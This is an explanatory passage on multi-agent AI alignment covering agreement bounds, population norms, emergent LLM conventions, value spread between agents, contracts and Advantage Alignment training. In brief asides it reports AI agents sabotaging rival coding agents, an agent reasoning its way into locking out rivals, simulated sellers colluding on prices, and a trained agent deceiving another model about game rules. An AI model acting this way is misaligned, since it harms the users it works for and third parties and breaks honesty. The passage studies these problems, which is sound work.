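$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The bound includes a factor of M because each objective may need its own conversation. The N² comes from the number of pairs of agents, which is 45 for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100. The logarithm comes from the precision required, since it takes about 10 bits to state a number to the nearest thousandth. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening ε from a hundredth to a thousandth raises the bound by only half.

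This may not be much for computers. If we ignore the unknown constant factor, 1,000 agents with 1,000 objectives and an ε of a thousandth need about 10 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. If everyone on Earth were an agent, a single objective would take about 80 million terabytes. The bound also becomes unmanageable if there are too many objectives, for example because people want a separate rule for every situation.

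A stricter bound applies if the agents first work out a common set of starting beliefs and no message can change anyone's beliefs too sharply. It is

$$M N^2\,[\,D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\,],$$

where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. D can be enormous, since 30 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe over a billion situations. But the D term shrinks as beliefs get closer, and copies of one model may start out closer together than a group of people would.

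Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement in this model. Agents pass their current estimates around a network, and each surprising message lets someone rule out some situations. Once a common set of starting beliefs fits what they have said, they adopt it and keep talking until their estimates are close enough. The number of messages is at most on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

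Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128. For large populations, the amount of communication that Nayebi proves necessary is much smaller than the amount guaranteed to be enough with this method, so we don't know how quickly the amount actually needed grows.

The figures look even worse for agents with limited computing power. Nayebi calculates that two agents with one objective and very loose tolerances would need about 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps to agree, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. That is the guarantee for one method, which makes agents almost indistinguishable from perfect reasoners, and two people can agree much faster by reasoning less perfectly.

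### Testing the assumptions

The lower bounds describe the worst case, and the N² may overstate how much communication an ordinary discussion needs. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi gets the N² by adding up the communication for each pair of agents, without considering a coordinator. If every agent could put what it knows into a short message, a coordinator could collect the messages and send everyone the same answer, and the number of messages would grow with N. There are also fewer pairs to count if the AI agents only have to agree with a person, since one person and 99 agents form 99 such pairs.

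Nayebi argues that alignment can only be harder in practice, because real agents are less rational than those in the model and may lie. Lying probably does make it harder, but less rational agents can also agree too easily. In the evacuation example, weaker models often settled on East Town before anyone mentioned the fire. They agreed easily because they skipped the exchange of evidence that makes agreement useful.

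The agents in the model also already share the objectives and disagree only about how well each one is being met. They might all conclude that a plan scores 0.9 on privacy and 0.4 on speed, but they would still have to decide which matters more. The bounds don't include the work of choosing these weights, which is often what people argue about. The agents could also agree on an estimate, such as the plan's effect on privacy, and all be wrong.

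### Fewer objectives and rougher agreement

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should agree on a short list. Cutting 100 objectives to 5 would reduce the first bound by 95%. In follow-up work, Nayebi proposes a list of five goals for corrigibility, in strict order. An agent must first defer to people, then keep its off switch working, then tell the truth, then avoid irreversible effects, and finally try to do its task well. A lower goal can never outweigh a higher one, so nobody has to decide how to weigh honesty against completing tasks.

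Strict priorities could leave an agent unable to get anything done, because almost any action could slightly affect the top goal. The proposal tries to avoid this by making the first four goals simple tests of the agent's next action. But these tests don't settle disputes between users. The Rust, Go and TypeScript agents could all pass them and still not know which language to use. Someone would also have to decide whom the agents defer to when their users give conflicting orders, and individually corrigible agents may not stay corrigible as a group.

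Agents can also save effort by accepting rougher agreement. Relaxing ε from a thousandth to a tenth cuts the lower bound by two thirds and makes the second term of the upper bound 10,000 times smaller. Nayebi also notes that agents can agree on the best action without agreeing on exact values, as Alice's and Bob's coding agents did when both put the security fix first. Similarly, under Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking, systems only have to avoid options that nearly everyone considers worse.

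When users disagree even about which action is best, one option from social choice theory is to choose by lottery. If each of the three languages has a one-third chance, no language would win a majority vote against the lottery's pick more often than it would lose. Each user also gets an equal chance, which answers the complaint about the last crate. But a lottery based only on rankings can't account for the possibility that a change of language might ruin one user and merely annoy another.

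Methods of this kind could matter for training, because developers often train language models on feedback from raters who choose the better of two answers. These choices rank the answers but don't show how strongly a rater prefers one. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no system trained on human feedback can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, need only a manageable amount of data and computing, and withstand manipulation and changed conditions.

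Polling a random sample shows the tension between the first two. A sample of 1,000 people usually estimates a yes-or-no opinion to within about 3 percentage points, however large the population is, so the developer doesn't need to consult everyone. But the sample has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one person in a thousand. If the system affects that group more than anyone else, the developer should seek out its members, then decide how much weight to give them.

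### Getting people to adopt the combined objective

Even a fair objective helps only if people let their agents pursue it. Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between a loyal assistant and one that maximizes their combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loyal assistant always defects and the other always cooperates, so choosing an assistant means choosing whether to defect. Ana and Ben now face the same dilemma their assistants did, and both will pick the loyal assistant.

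A company can avoid this by requiring all its own agents to use the combined objective, but rival companies can't force it on one another. The objective also has to include everyone affected, since sellers who merged only their own goals would form a cartel. Rules that let each agent keep its own goal may be easier to adopt, because people can accept a limit on what their agents do without agreeing on how much each person's interests should count.

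## Choosing norms for a whole population of agents

A norm is a rule about what the members of a whole population may, must or must not do. Drivers with different destinations, for example, can share a road because they all keep to the same side. A rule against tampering with one another's accounts and programs would have forbidden most of the sabotage between the three coding agents. Each could have kept its target language under that rule, but it wouldn't have settled which language to use.

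### Scoring a norm against a value

To choose between norms, people need to know how each would affect the things they care about. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) uses a model to calculate this. In the model, the world is a set of states, and agents' actions move it from one state to another. A value is a preference over states that gives each move a score from −1 to 1, based on how desirable the new state is compared with the old one.

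A norm rules out some of the moves. Its alignment with a value *v* is the average score of the moves that remain possible:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{v} = \frac{1}{x\,l}\sum_{p=1}^{x}\sum_{d=1}^{l} \mathrm{Prf}_v(s_{p,d-1},\, s_{p,d}).$$

Here Prf is the score for moving from one state to the next, *x* is the number of sampled paths through the world, and *l* is the number of moves in each. Sampling is necessary because the number of paths grows quickly. Even ten rounds of a game between two agents with two choices each can play out in over a million ways.

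Montes and Sierra apply the model to a prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds. Each agent gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 9 and the other gets nothing. A state consists of the two agents' total winnings so far, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first value is equality, with the score

$$1 - 2\,\frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{x_1 + x_2}.$$

The second is personal gain, which scores a round at −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 when the agent gets 0, 3, 6 or 9. Montes and Sierra compare strategies in this game and leave norms to later work, but their formulas are enough to score some simple norms:

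| Norm | Equality | First agent's gain | Second agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must cooperate | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both must defect | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| They must take turns defecting | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| First must defect, second must cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| No norm, every choice equally likely | About 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring both agents to defect produces perfect equality but lowers gain. Each agent ends up with 30 points, compared with an average of 45 under random play. Compulsory cooperation has the same equality score but gives each agent 60. Averaging the equality and gain scores doesn't solve the problem, because compulsory defection then scores 0.33 and random play about 0.23. A designer who weighted the two values equally would therefore prefer compulsory defection to random play, even though it leaves both agents with fewer points.

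The exact formula for a value matters too. Agents that take turns defecting finish with 45 points each, but the norm scores only 0.64 on equality because one agent is ahead after every odd-numbered round. It would score 1 if the formula compared only the final totals.

People who disagree about how to weigh equality against gain can still agree on some of these comparisons. For example, compulsory cooperation does at least as well as random play, turn-taking and compulsory defection on both values, for both agents. This is an advantage over merging everyone's goals into one objective, which requires weights from the start. But when one norm is better for equality and another is better for gain, someone must still decide which value matters more.

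### The choices that a norm leaves open

Most norms leave agents some choice, and the formula gives every permitted path the same weight, as if agents chose at random. Gain-seeking agents won't choose at random. In this game, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 6, whatever the other does. Without a norm, two gain-seeking agents that ignore each other's past moves will therefore always defect, and each will score −0.33 on gain, not the 0 that the formula gives.

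Montes and Sierra therefore define an alignment equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can improve its alignment with its own value by changing only its own strategy. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the game lasts one round and agents value only their payoffs. Pareto optimality works the same way here, with alignment in place of payoffs. Montes and Sierra first looked at agents that cooperate with a fixed probability in every round:

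| What the agents value | Alignment equilibrium | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Both value equality | Both cooperate equally often | Only if both always cooperate or both always defect |
| Both value gain | Both always defect | No |
| One values gain, the other equality | Both always defect | No |

The mixed pair gives the most surprising result. One agent values equality, which sounds good for society, but this does not help its partner here. The agent copies its partner's defection because 30 points each is as equal as 60 points each. If both switched to cooperating, the partner's gain score would rise from −0.33 to 0.33 and equality would stay at 1.

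The result changes if the agent that values equality responds to its partner's moves. Suppose it plays tit-for-tat, copying its partner's previous move. Whenever the gain-seeking partner cooperates, it gives up 3 now and gets 6 back in the next round, so it does best by always cooperating. This outcome is Pareto optimal. When the agent that valued gain was the responsive one, both agents ended up defecting.

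Montes and Sierra considered only a few strategies, and they haven't shown when an alignment equilibrium exists. They also list some equilibria that don't fit their own definition. One pairs tit-for-tat with a gain-seeking agent that always defects, though that agent would earn more by cooperating. They propose studying taxes, fines and bans next. In their model, agents can't make a forbidden move. Access controls can enforce a few rules about software this strictly, but agents can break most norms.

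### Norms and values that change over time

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers norms that members may break if they can justify it. It treats each agent and its principal as a pair and holds the principal accountable for what the pair does. A system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values, so that members can follow the norms without acting against their values.

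This idea differs from an alignment equilibrium, which means only that no agent can do better by itself. But it is unclear how the idea applies to a social dilemma. A rule that makes two gain-seeking agents cooperate stops each from making the move it prefers, yet both gain more than they would without the rule. Ajmeri and colleagues want to measure misalignment for both individual members and the whole system, and in this case the two measures could give different results.

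Ajmeri and colleagues expect any equilibrium to be temporary, because members come and go, values shift and circumstances change. The organization can respond by revising its norms, for example by dropping a vaccination requirement once a pandemic ends. Members can also reconsider their own priorities, which Ajmeri and colleagues call value reflection. Revising norms keeps outdated rules from staying in force, and value reflection keeps the organization from constantly adjusting its norms to passing demands.

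Compliance rates are a poor guide to whether norms need revising, since members may obey a bad rule out of fear of punishment. A pattern of violations suggests that the rule no longer fits, though a single violation may mean nothing. Ajmeri and colleagues propose letting members test a norm by breaking it in low-risk ways and explaining why. This could reveal bad rules, but it is risky with agents that are good at justifying themselves, like the Mythos Preview agent that reasoned its way into locking out its rivals.

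An AI agent is supposed to represent its principal's values, so if it adjusts them through value reflection to fit a norm, it may stop doing what its principal wants. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that the agent consult its principal when necessary. Their equilibrium depends only on the members' values and norms, so a cartel whose minimum price suits every seller would count as a perfect fit between the two.

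The paper sets out a research agenda and includes no experiment. It proposes several indices of misalignment but gives no formula for them. It also describes two tipping points, one where a change in values forces a change in norms and one where a norm changes people's values, but nobody yet knows how to locate either.

### Universal, national and organizational values

A population that spans countries and companies also needs to know whose values its norms should reflect. In a survey of more than 200 publications, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish three levels:

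| Level | Whose values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | People in general | Avoiding harm, fairness, privacy |
| Meso | A country, culture or industry | The European Union's legal protection of privacy |
| Micro | An organization, often for one task | AstraZeneca's principles for its use of AI |

Higher-level values constrain lower-level ones. A general-purpose agent may need to satisfy only the macro level, but one that screens job applicants for a particular firm must satisfy all three levels. Zeng and colleagues give the example of Amazon's résumé screener, which the company abandoned because it discriminated against women. They argue that such a system should meet the requirements of law, equality and privacy before it tries to improve hiring results.

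This ordering helps only when the conflicting values are at different levels. Huawei handles differences between countries by publishing separate compliance guides for each jurisdiction, which works when a system can follow one country's rules at a time. In the earthquake example, two governments want the same supplies for their own citizens, and both preferences belong to the meso level.

The survey deliberately leaves out individuals' values. The Rust, Go and TypeScript users could work for the same company in the same country and agree on everything in the table, and their agents would still clash. The scheme helps designers check whether they have overlooked a law or a company policy when choosing a norm, but Zeng and colleagues don't test whether agents designed with it behave better.

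They also discuss how a group's structure affects its values, drawing on theories of human organizations. In a strict hierarchy, a developer can concentrate on aligning the agent at the top. But information gets filtered on the way down, so agents at the bottom may only partly understand the values they are meant to follow. Similarly, in Shen and colleagues' consultancy teams, agents with narrow tasks often didn't consider ethics at all. In a group of equals, one bad agent does less damage, but the group needs more communication to settle conflicts.

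### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also develop rules without a designer. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters each. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

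The groups using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter by about round 15. Those using Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed. So a population can share a convention even if no member knows that the population exists.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may only be repeating what they learned in training. They showed the game's rules to 14 models. Most recognized it as a coordination game and said the best move after a success is to repeat it. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation's code makes agreement trivial, because after a match it cuts each agent's list of words down to the one that matched.

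Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this explains how two agents agree but not how 24 do. If each pair stuck to its first success, the group would stay split between several letters. The models they questioned also answered as if they were playing against a single opponent, so they were probably not reproducing a known result about populations. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents simply followed a script, but familiarity with such games could still have made coordination easier, and agents might do worse in a situation unlike any in their training.

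A more serious limitation is that agents give up nothing by following this convention, since all ten letters are equally good and both agents want to match. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gives up 3 points whenever it follows a norm of cooperation. The experiment therefore shows that agents can coordinate when they have every reason to, but it provides no evidence that they would keep following a norm that lowers their own score. Agents can also settle on conventions that harm outsiders, as Anthropic's simulated sellers did when they matched one another's prices.

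Tests of single agents don't reliably predict which convention a population will adopt. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and in the second interaction they chose it 48.7% of the time. By the third, the figure was 56.3%, because the agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed in the reverse order went back to Q only 45% of the time. As more agents used M, it succeeded more often, and most groups settled on it. This bias is harmless when the options are letters, but a similar one could matter if they were, say, two ways of ranking patients.

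### How a minority overturns a convention

Once a group had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. Experiments with people have put the necessary share at about 25%. With language models it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48 running on Llama 3) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favored letter even without any added agents.

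A designer who wants a norm to last should check whether the agents would drift toward it on their own. If they wouldn't, a few stubborn or compromised agents may be able to replace it. People could also use this effect to correct a bad convention, since they might need to change only a few agents.

Short memories may make a convention easier to overturn. Suppose a quarter of the agents are committed to the new letter, and the others use whichever letter most of their recent partners used. At first, about 16% of agents that remember three partners will have seen mostly the new letter, compared with 10% of agents that remember five. The Llama 3 agents that gave way to a single dissenter remembered three interactions, while the other models' agents remembered five. Memory length may therefore partly explain the difference between models.

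### How one agent's values spread

Agents can influence one another's values as well as their conventions. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this for 56 values from a standard psychological survey. For each value they wrote ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities. An agent read five other agents' answers before giving its own, and a separate model scored each answer from 0 (rejects the value) to 10 (endorses it). The researchers told some of the five to take an extreme position. They then fitted a line,

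$$y = \beta \bar{x} + c,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score of the answers the agent read, *y* is its own score and *c* is a constant. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others, and one with a β of 1 moves as far as they do.

| Model | Average β | Change if the others' average falls by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | −2.2 |
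| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 | −1.3 |

Susceptibility also depended on which value was involved. For Qwen3-8B, β was 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns, but it averaged 0.45 for values concerning other people's welfare. This is mildly encouraging for norms based on such values, although the agents still moved almost half as far as their peers. Agents also moved further when the answers they read came from peers with varied backgrounds.

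Some of this effect is a response to peers' confidence. In a test on ten values, peers that sounded very confident but expressed no particular value shifted the agent's score by 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 for peers that argued for or against the value being tested. So about a third of the effect may have little to do with values.

Liu and colleagues also changed one agent's values in a network and measured the effect on the final outputs. They call the ratio of the output change to the agent's change system susceptibility. Calculated from the shift the agent actually made, it averaged 0.21 in a mesh, 0.16 in a chain and 0.11 in a tree. A 5-point shift in one agent therefore moved the final outputs by about 1 point in the mesh and half a point in the tree. Changes spread most from central agents, and least when the altered agent was also reading many unaffected ones.

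In networks with several layers, changes in high-β values lasted much longer. If each layer passed on exactly a fraction β of the change, 94% of it would remain after three layers for a value with a β of 0.98, 21% for a β of 0.59, and 2% for a β of 0.28.

Changes faded even less in a more realistic test, in which a planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it and a reviser polished it. Liu and colleagues told only the planner to favor a particular value. When that value was detachment, the outline, draft and final text scored 7.00, 7.00 and 6.89 for it on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3 throughout without the instruction. When it was national security, all three scored 7, compared with 4, although its β of 0.81 would predict a loss of about a third over two steps. The drafter and reviser probably kept the planner's slant because their job was to carry out the plan, not to form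 an opinion. Many teams of agents work this way, so β may understate how far one agent's values can spread.

These results come from older models and measure what agents say rather than what they do. When Liu and colleagues wrote new questions for the same values, the ranking of values by susceptibility correlated only moderately with the original (0.60).

One recommendation is to put models that are less susceptible to influence from other agents near the end of a chain, and to monitor the most susceptible values. But an agent that resists bad influence may resist correction too. If an organization revises a norm and expects agents to pick it up from one another, the least susceptible agents will be the slowest to change.

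### Agents that can't follow the norm

These proposals all assume that agents can know, remember and follow a norm, but agents with different skills and memories won't do so equally well.

In the letter game, agents learned the convention by losing points. After a failure, they switched letters about 97% of the time in the two-letter version, so a newcomer would learn the convention quickly. But an agent that leaks a patient's records may never find out that it broke a rule. For norms like this, someone has to tell each agent the rule, including agents whose narrow tasks seem unrelated to it.

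A convention that exists only in agents' recent memories is also fragile. If an operator cleared every agent's memory at once, the group would have to form a convention again and could settle on a different letter. Putting the norm in each agent's permanent instructions avoids this, as long as the agent's software never cuts the norm to save space.

Even agents that remember a norm perfectly may make mistakes in applying it. Consider two possible norms for Montes and Sierra's game, played for 100 rounds. One tells agents always to cooperate. The other tells them to cooperate first and then copy their partner's previous move. The table shows the average points per round for an agent that tries to follow the norm:

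| Norm | No mistakes | Both do the opposite 5% of the time | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 6 | 5.85 | 0 |
| Copy the partner | 6 | 4.63 | 2.97 |

When agents copy each other, one mistake leads to a series of retaliations, and after enough rounds they do no better than if they had chosen at random. Copying also requires each agent to see and remember what its partner did. Always cooperating requires no memory and limits the damage from mistakes, but it gives an agent no protection against a partner that ignores the norm.

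The best norm depends on which agents have to follow it. Always cooperating suits well-meaning agents that often make mistakes, while copying what the other agent did suits careful agents that may meet cheats. A population with both kinds may need different rules for different members. For example, a weak coding agent could follow a rule against changing files it didn't create, while a stronger one could edit shared files after checking who else is using them.

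Choosing a norm that agents can follow doesn't give them a reason to follow it. Under a rule of always cooperating, an agent still earns 3 extra points each time it defects, so the rule will probably need rewards or penalties to enforce it.

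## Contracts and training that make cooperation pay

Penalties can make cooperation an agent's best choice, so that following a norm no longer costs it anything. Agents can agree on such penalties in a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose they first sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 3:

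| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| First agent defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

An agent now gets 3 if it cooperates, whatever the other does, and 2 or 1 if it defects. Ana's and Ben's assistants are still as loyal to their users, but both will cooperate, which raises the users' total from 2 to 6. Both assistants have a reason to sign, since each expects only 1 without the contract. The penalty also applies in the same round, so it works on an agent with a discount factor of 0.3, which the threat of later retaliation would not deter.

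### Detection and the size of the fine

The contract works only if someone can show who defected. Suppose a defection comes to light with probability *p*. Against a cooperator, a defector expects 5 − 3*p* and a cooperator gets 3, so cooperation pays at least as well when

$$5 - 3p \le 3, \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Against a defector, cooperating brings 3*p* and defecting brings 1, so cooperating is at least as good once *p* reaches one third. When *p* is between one third and two thirds, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, and both may defect in case the other cooperates.

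A bigger fine can make up for poor records, but false accusations work against it. If the fine is *F* and the records wrongly blame a cooperator with probability *f*, cooperation pays when

$$(p - f)\,F \ge 2.$$

| Chance of catching a defection | Fine needed with no false accusations | Fine needed if 5% of cooperators get the blame |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2.1 |
| 67% | 3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 4.4 |
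| 25% | 8 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 |

Large fines also cause problems. An agent can't pay more than it has, so someone may need to hold a deposit. An agent that receives a fine of 20 from its partner gains more than it would from six rounds of mutual cooperation, so it has a strong motive to forge evidence. Paying the fine to a neutral party would remove that motive, but the contract would then have to fine every defector, even when both agents defect. Otherwise, an agent that expects its partner to defect would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

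The agents don't need to remember anything, as long as whoever enforces the contract can read a reliable log. A shared codebase usually has one, so it is easy to prove that an agent deleted a rival's work. It is much harder to prove that an agent lied about what its user was willing to pay.

### Formal contracts among learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts among agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning they learn to repeat whatever has brought them reward. These agents were small neural networks, not language models. One agent proposes a contract, and any other can veto it. The contract transfers reward between agents depending on what happens, and it can include a transfer for signing. Agents can still take any action, but they can't avoid the transfers.

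Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats gives the highest possible total payoff. No agent will sign a contract that gives it less than it would get without one, so the proposer can keep at most the total payoff minus what the others would get without a contract. The proposer therefore has an incentive to make the total as large as possible.

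The proposing agent also keeps the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ana's assistant could propose the fine of 3 plus a signing fee of 2 from Ben. Ben's assistant would accept, because Ben would still get 3 − 2 = 1, the same as without a deal. Ana would end up with 5. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest capping the transfers when this is unfair, though a cap may reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because the total may then fall short of the best possible.

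The experiments tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, and agents earn reward only by eating apples. Selfish agents therefore leave the river dirty. The contract made the other agents transfer some of their reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 in reward for every moment of delay, and the cars in front of it lose 1. The cars won't give way without compensation, but the ambulance can transfer enough reward to cover their loss and still be better off.

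In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total reward at all three group sizes. Agents that could only give each other gifts did about as badly as agents trained separately, since a selfish agent has no reason to give anything once it has benefited. In larger games of Cleanup, standard training with contracts also fell short, probably because agents judged contracts before learning how to act under them. The researchers then trained the agents on random contracts before letting them choose contracts. With this method, contracts did at least as well as a single controller for all the agents in nearly every complex game.

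These results come from settings with perfect enforcement. The researchers wrote each type of contract by hand, including what it paid for, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. For an agent that works in a company's email and files, finding terms that capture what matters could be the hardest part.

### When valuations are private

The theorem also assumes that every agent knows the others' payoffs. Agents that bargain for different people usually don't. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private valuations limit what any trading arrangement can achieve. In their model, only the seller knows what an item is worth to her, and only the buyer knows what it is worth to him. The two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade makes sense. No arrangement can then guarantee all of the following:

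- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither side can gain by misrepresenting its value.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an item are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and in one case the seller's is $40 and the buyer's is $60. Charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value can make honesty safe, because neither can improve its own price by lying. But the buyer then pays $40 and the seller receives $60, so someone else must supply the other $20. Averaged over all possible pairs of values, this subsidy equals the gain from trade, and no cheaper scheme satisfies the other conditions.

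Without a subsidy, some good deals will fail. Suppose both sides submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of hers plus $25. The buyer in the example offers $48.33 and the seller asks for $51.67, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at $50. They trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. This captures 84% of the possible gain, the most any arrangement without a subsidy can achieve in this example.

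Better negotiators wouldn't help, because the theorem assumes perfect reasoning. Two faithful, highly skilled agents can therefore miss a deal that both their users want. A company can order its own agents to trade, which removes the condition that participation is voluntary. Separate owners could share their private valuations, but an agent that does so alone may get a worse deal, like the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment who revealed their budgets. The loss from missed deals also shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers. It disappears if the buyer's lowest possible valuation is above the seller's highest, because they can then trade at a fixed price between the two.

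### Punishment and reputation

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also discourage lies by punishing a liar or warning others about it, if the truth comes out later. The contract above pays the victim, but punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off. Suppose one agent keeps defecting against nine others. Any of the nine can stop it at a loss of 1 to itself, and each would gain 0.5. Together they would gain 4.5, but each is better off waiting for another to act. With a complete and accurate reputation record, agents could refuse to deal with a known cheat, and they would lose less than by punishing it.

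Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models learn to keep each other honest in this way. In their game Trust-and-Split, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents send each other one message, then state how many coins they want, and a formula scales the claims down if they total more than ten. Both hands and both claims become public before the next round, so each agent can see whether the other lied.

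The agents average 50 per round if both tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, but only 27.5 if both always claim everything. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in the ordinary way, rewarding each agent for its own score. All of them became greedy in this game and two others. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands truthfully and then claimed every coin, so honest communication alone didn't produce cooperation.

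More capable models that hadn't trained for the game were easy to exploit. An agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to take advantage of it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. A model told to reward cooperation and punish defection did so in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest case, but the same instruction didn't produce reliable cooperation in the two coin and item games.

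### How Advantage Alignment changes an agent's update

Ordinary training treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, even though that agent is learning too. After each game, the agent compares how well each action turned out with how well it expected to do at that point. The difference is the action's advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other agent does, so the agent gradually learns to defect.

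Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, changed the update to include this. They assume that the other agent tries to maximize its own reward, and that the more an action is worth to it, the more often it chooses that action. The new update follows in three steps:

1. My reward depends on what you do, so I want you to repeat the actions that were good for me.
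2. You will repeat them if they turn out well for you.
3. How well they turn out depends partly on what I do afterwards, so I should help you after you have helped me and hurt you after you have hurt me.

In the mathematics, this adds one term to the advantage that the agent uses in its update:

$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

Here $A^1_t$ is the agent's own advantage in round *t*, and $A^2_t$ is the other agent's. The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, and recent rounds count most because γ is below 1. The constant β reflects how strongly the other agent responds to rewards.

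For example, let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and defecting has an advantage of +1 for the agent and −2 for its partner. The agent's past advantage is then +2 if its partner cooperated in the previous round and −2 if its partner defected.

| Partner's last move | Agent's move now | Ordinary update | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
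| Cooperated | Cooperate | −1 | +2.24 |
| Cooperated | Defect | +1 | −2.24 |
| Defected | Cooperate | −1 | −4.24 |
| Defected | Defect | +1 | +4.24 |

The ordinary update always favors defection, while Advantage Alignment favors tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Earlier methods had reached the same strategy by simulating how the other agent would learn. One of them, LOLA, is impractical for a language model because its computation grows with the square of the network's size. Advantage Alignment needs only the two agents' advantages.

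Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term disappears once the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. This keeps a good equilibrium stable, but permanent defection is an equilibrium too. The method can steer agents away from mutual defection while they are still learning, but it doesn't help them leave it once they have settled there.

### Results in small networks and language models

Duque and colleagues trained small networks that learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a negotiation over items, the networks cooperated with copies of themselves and did not give in to agents that always demanded the maximum. Networks trained to maximize everyone's total reward also cooperated with each other, but they kept cooperating with greedy partners and lost out.

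The hardest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents gather apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit the others scores 1, the copies scored 1.63 each, and the best alternative method scored 0.94. The researchers picked the best of ten training runs, as the contest's rules allow, so a typical run would probably do worse.

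Piche and colleagues then adapted the method to Qwen2.5-7B. They compared outcomes across games that shared the same random events, so that luck affected the updates less, and had the model play against older versions of itself. The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named on the left:

| | Against greedy | Against always cooperative | Against Advantage Alignment |
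|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (ordinary training) | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Always cooperative (trained on total reward) | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
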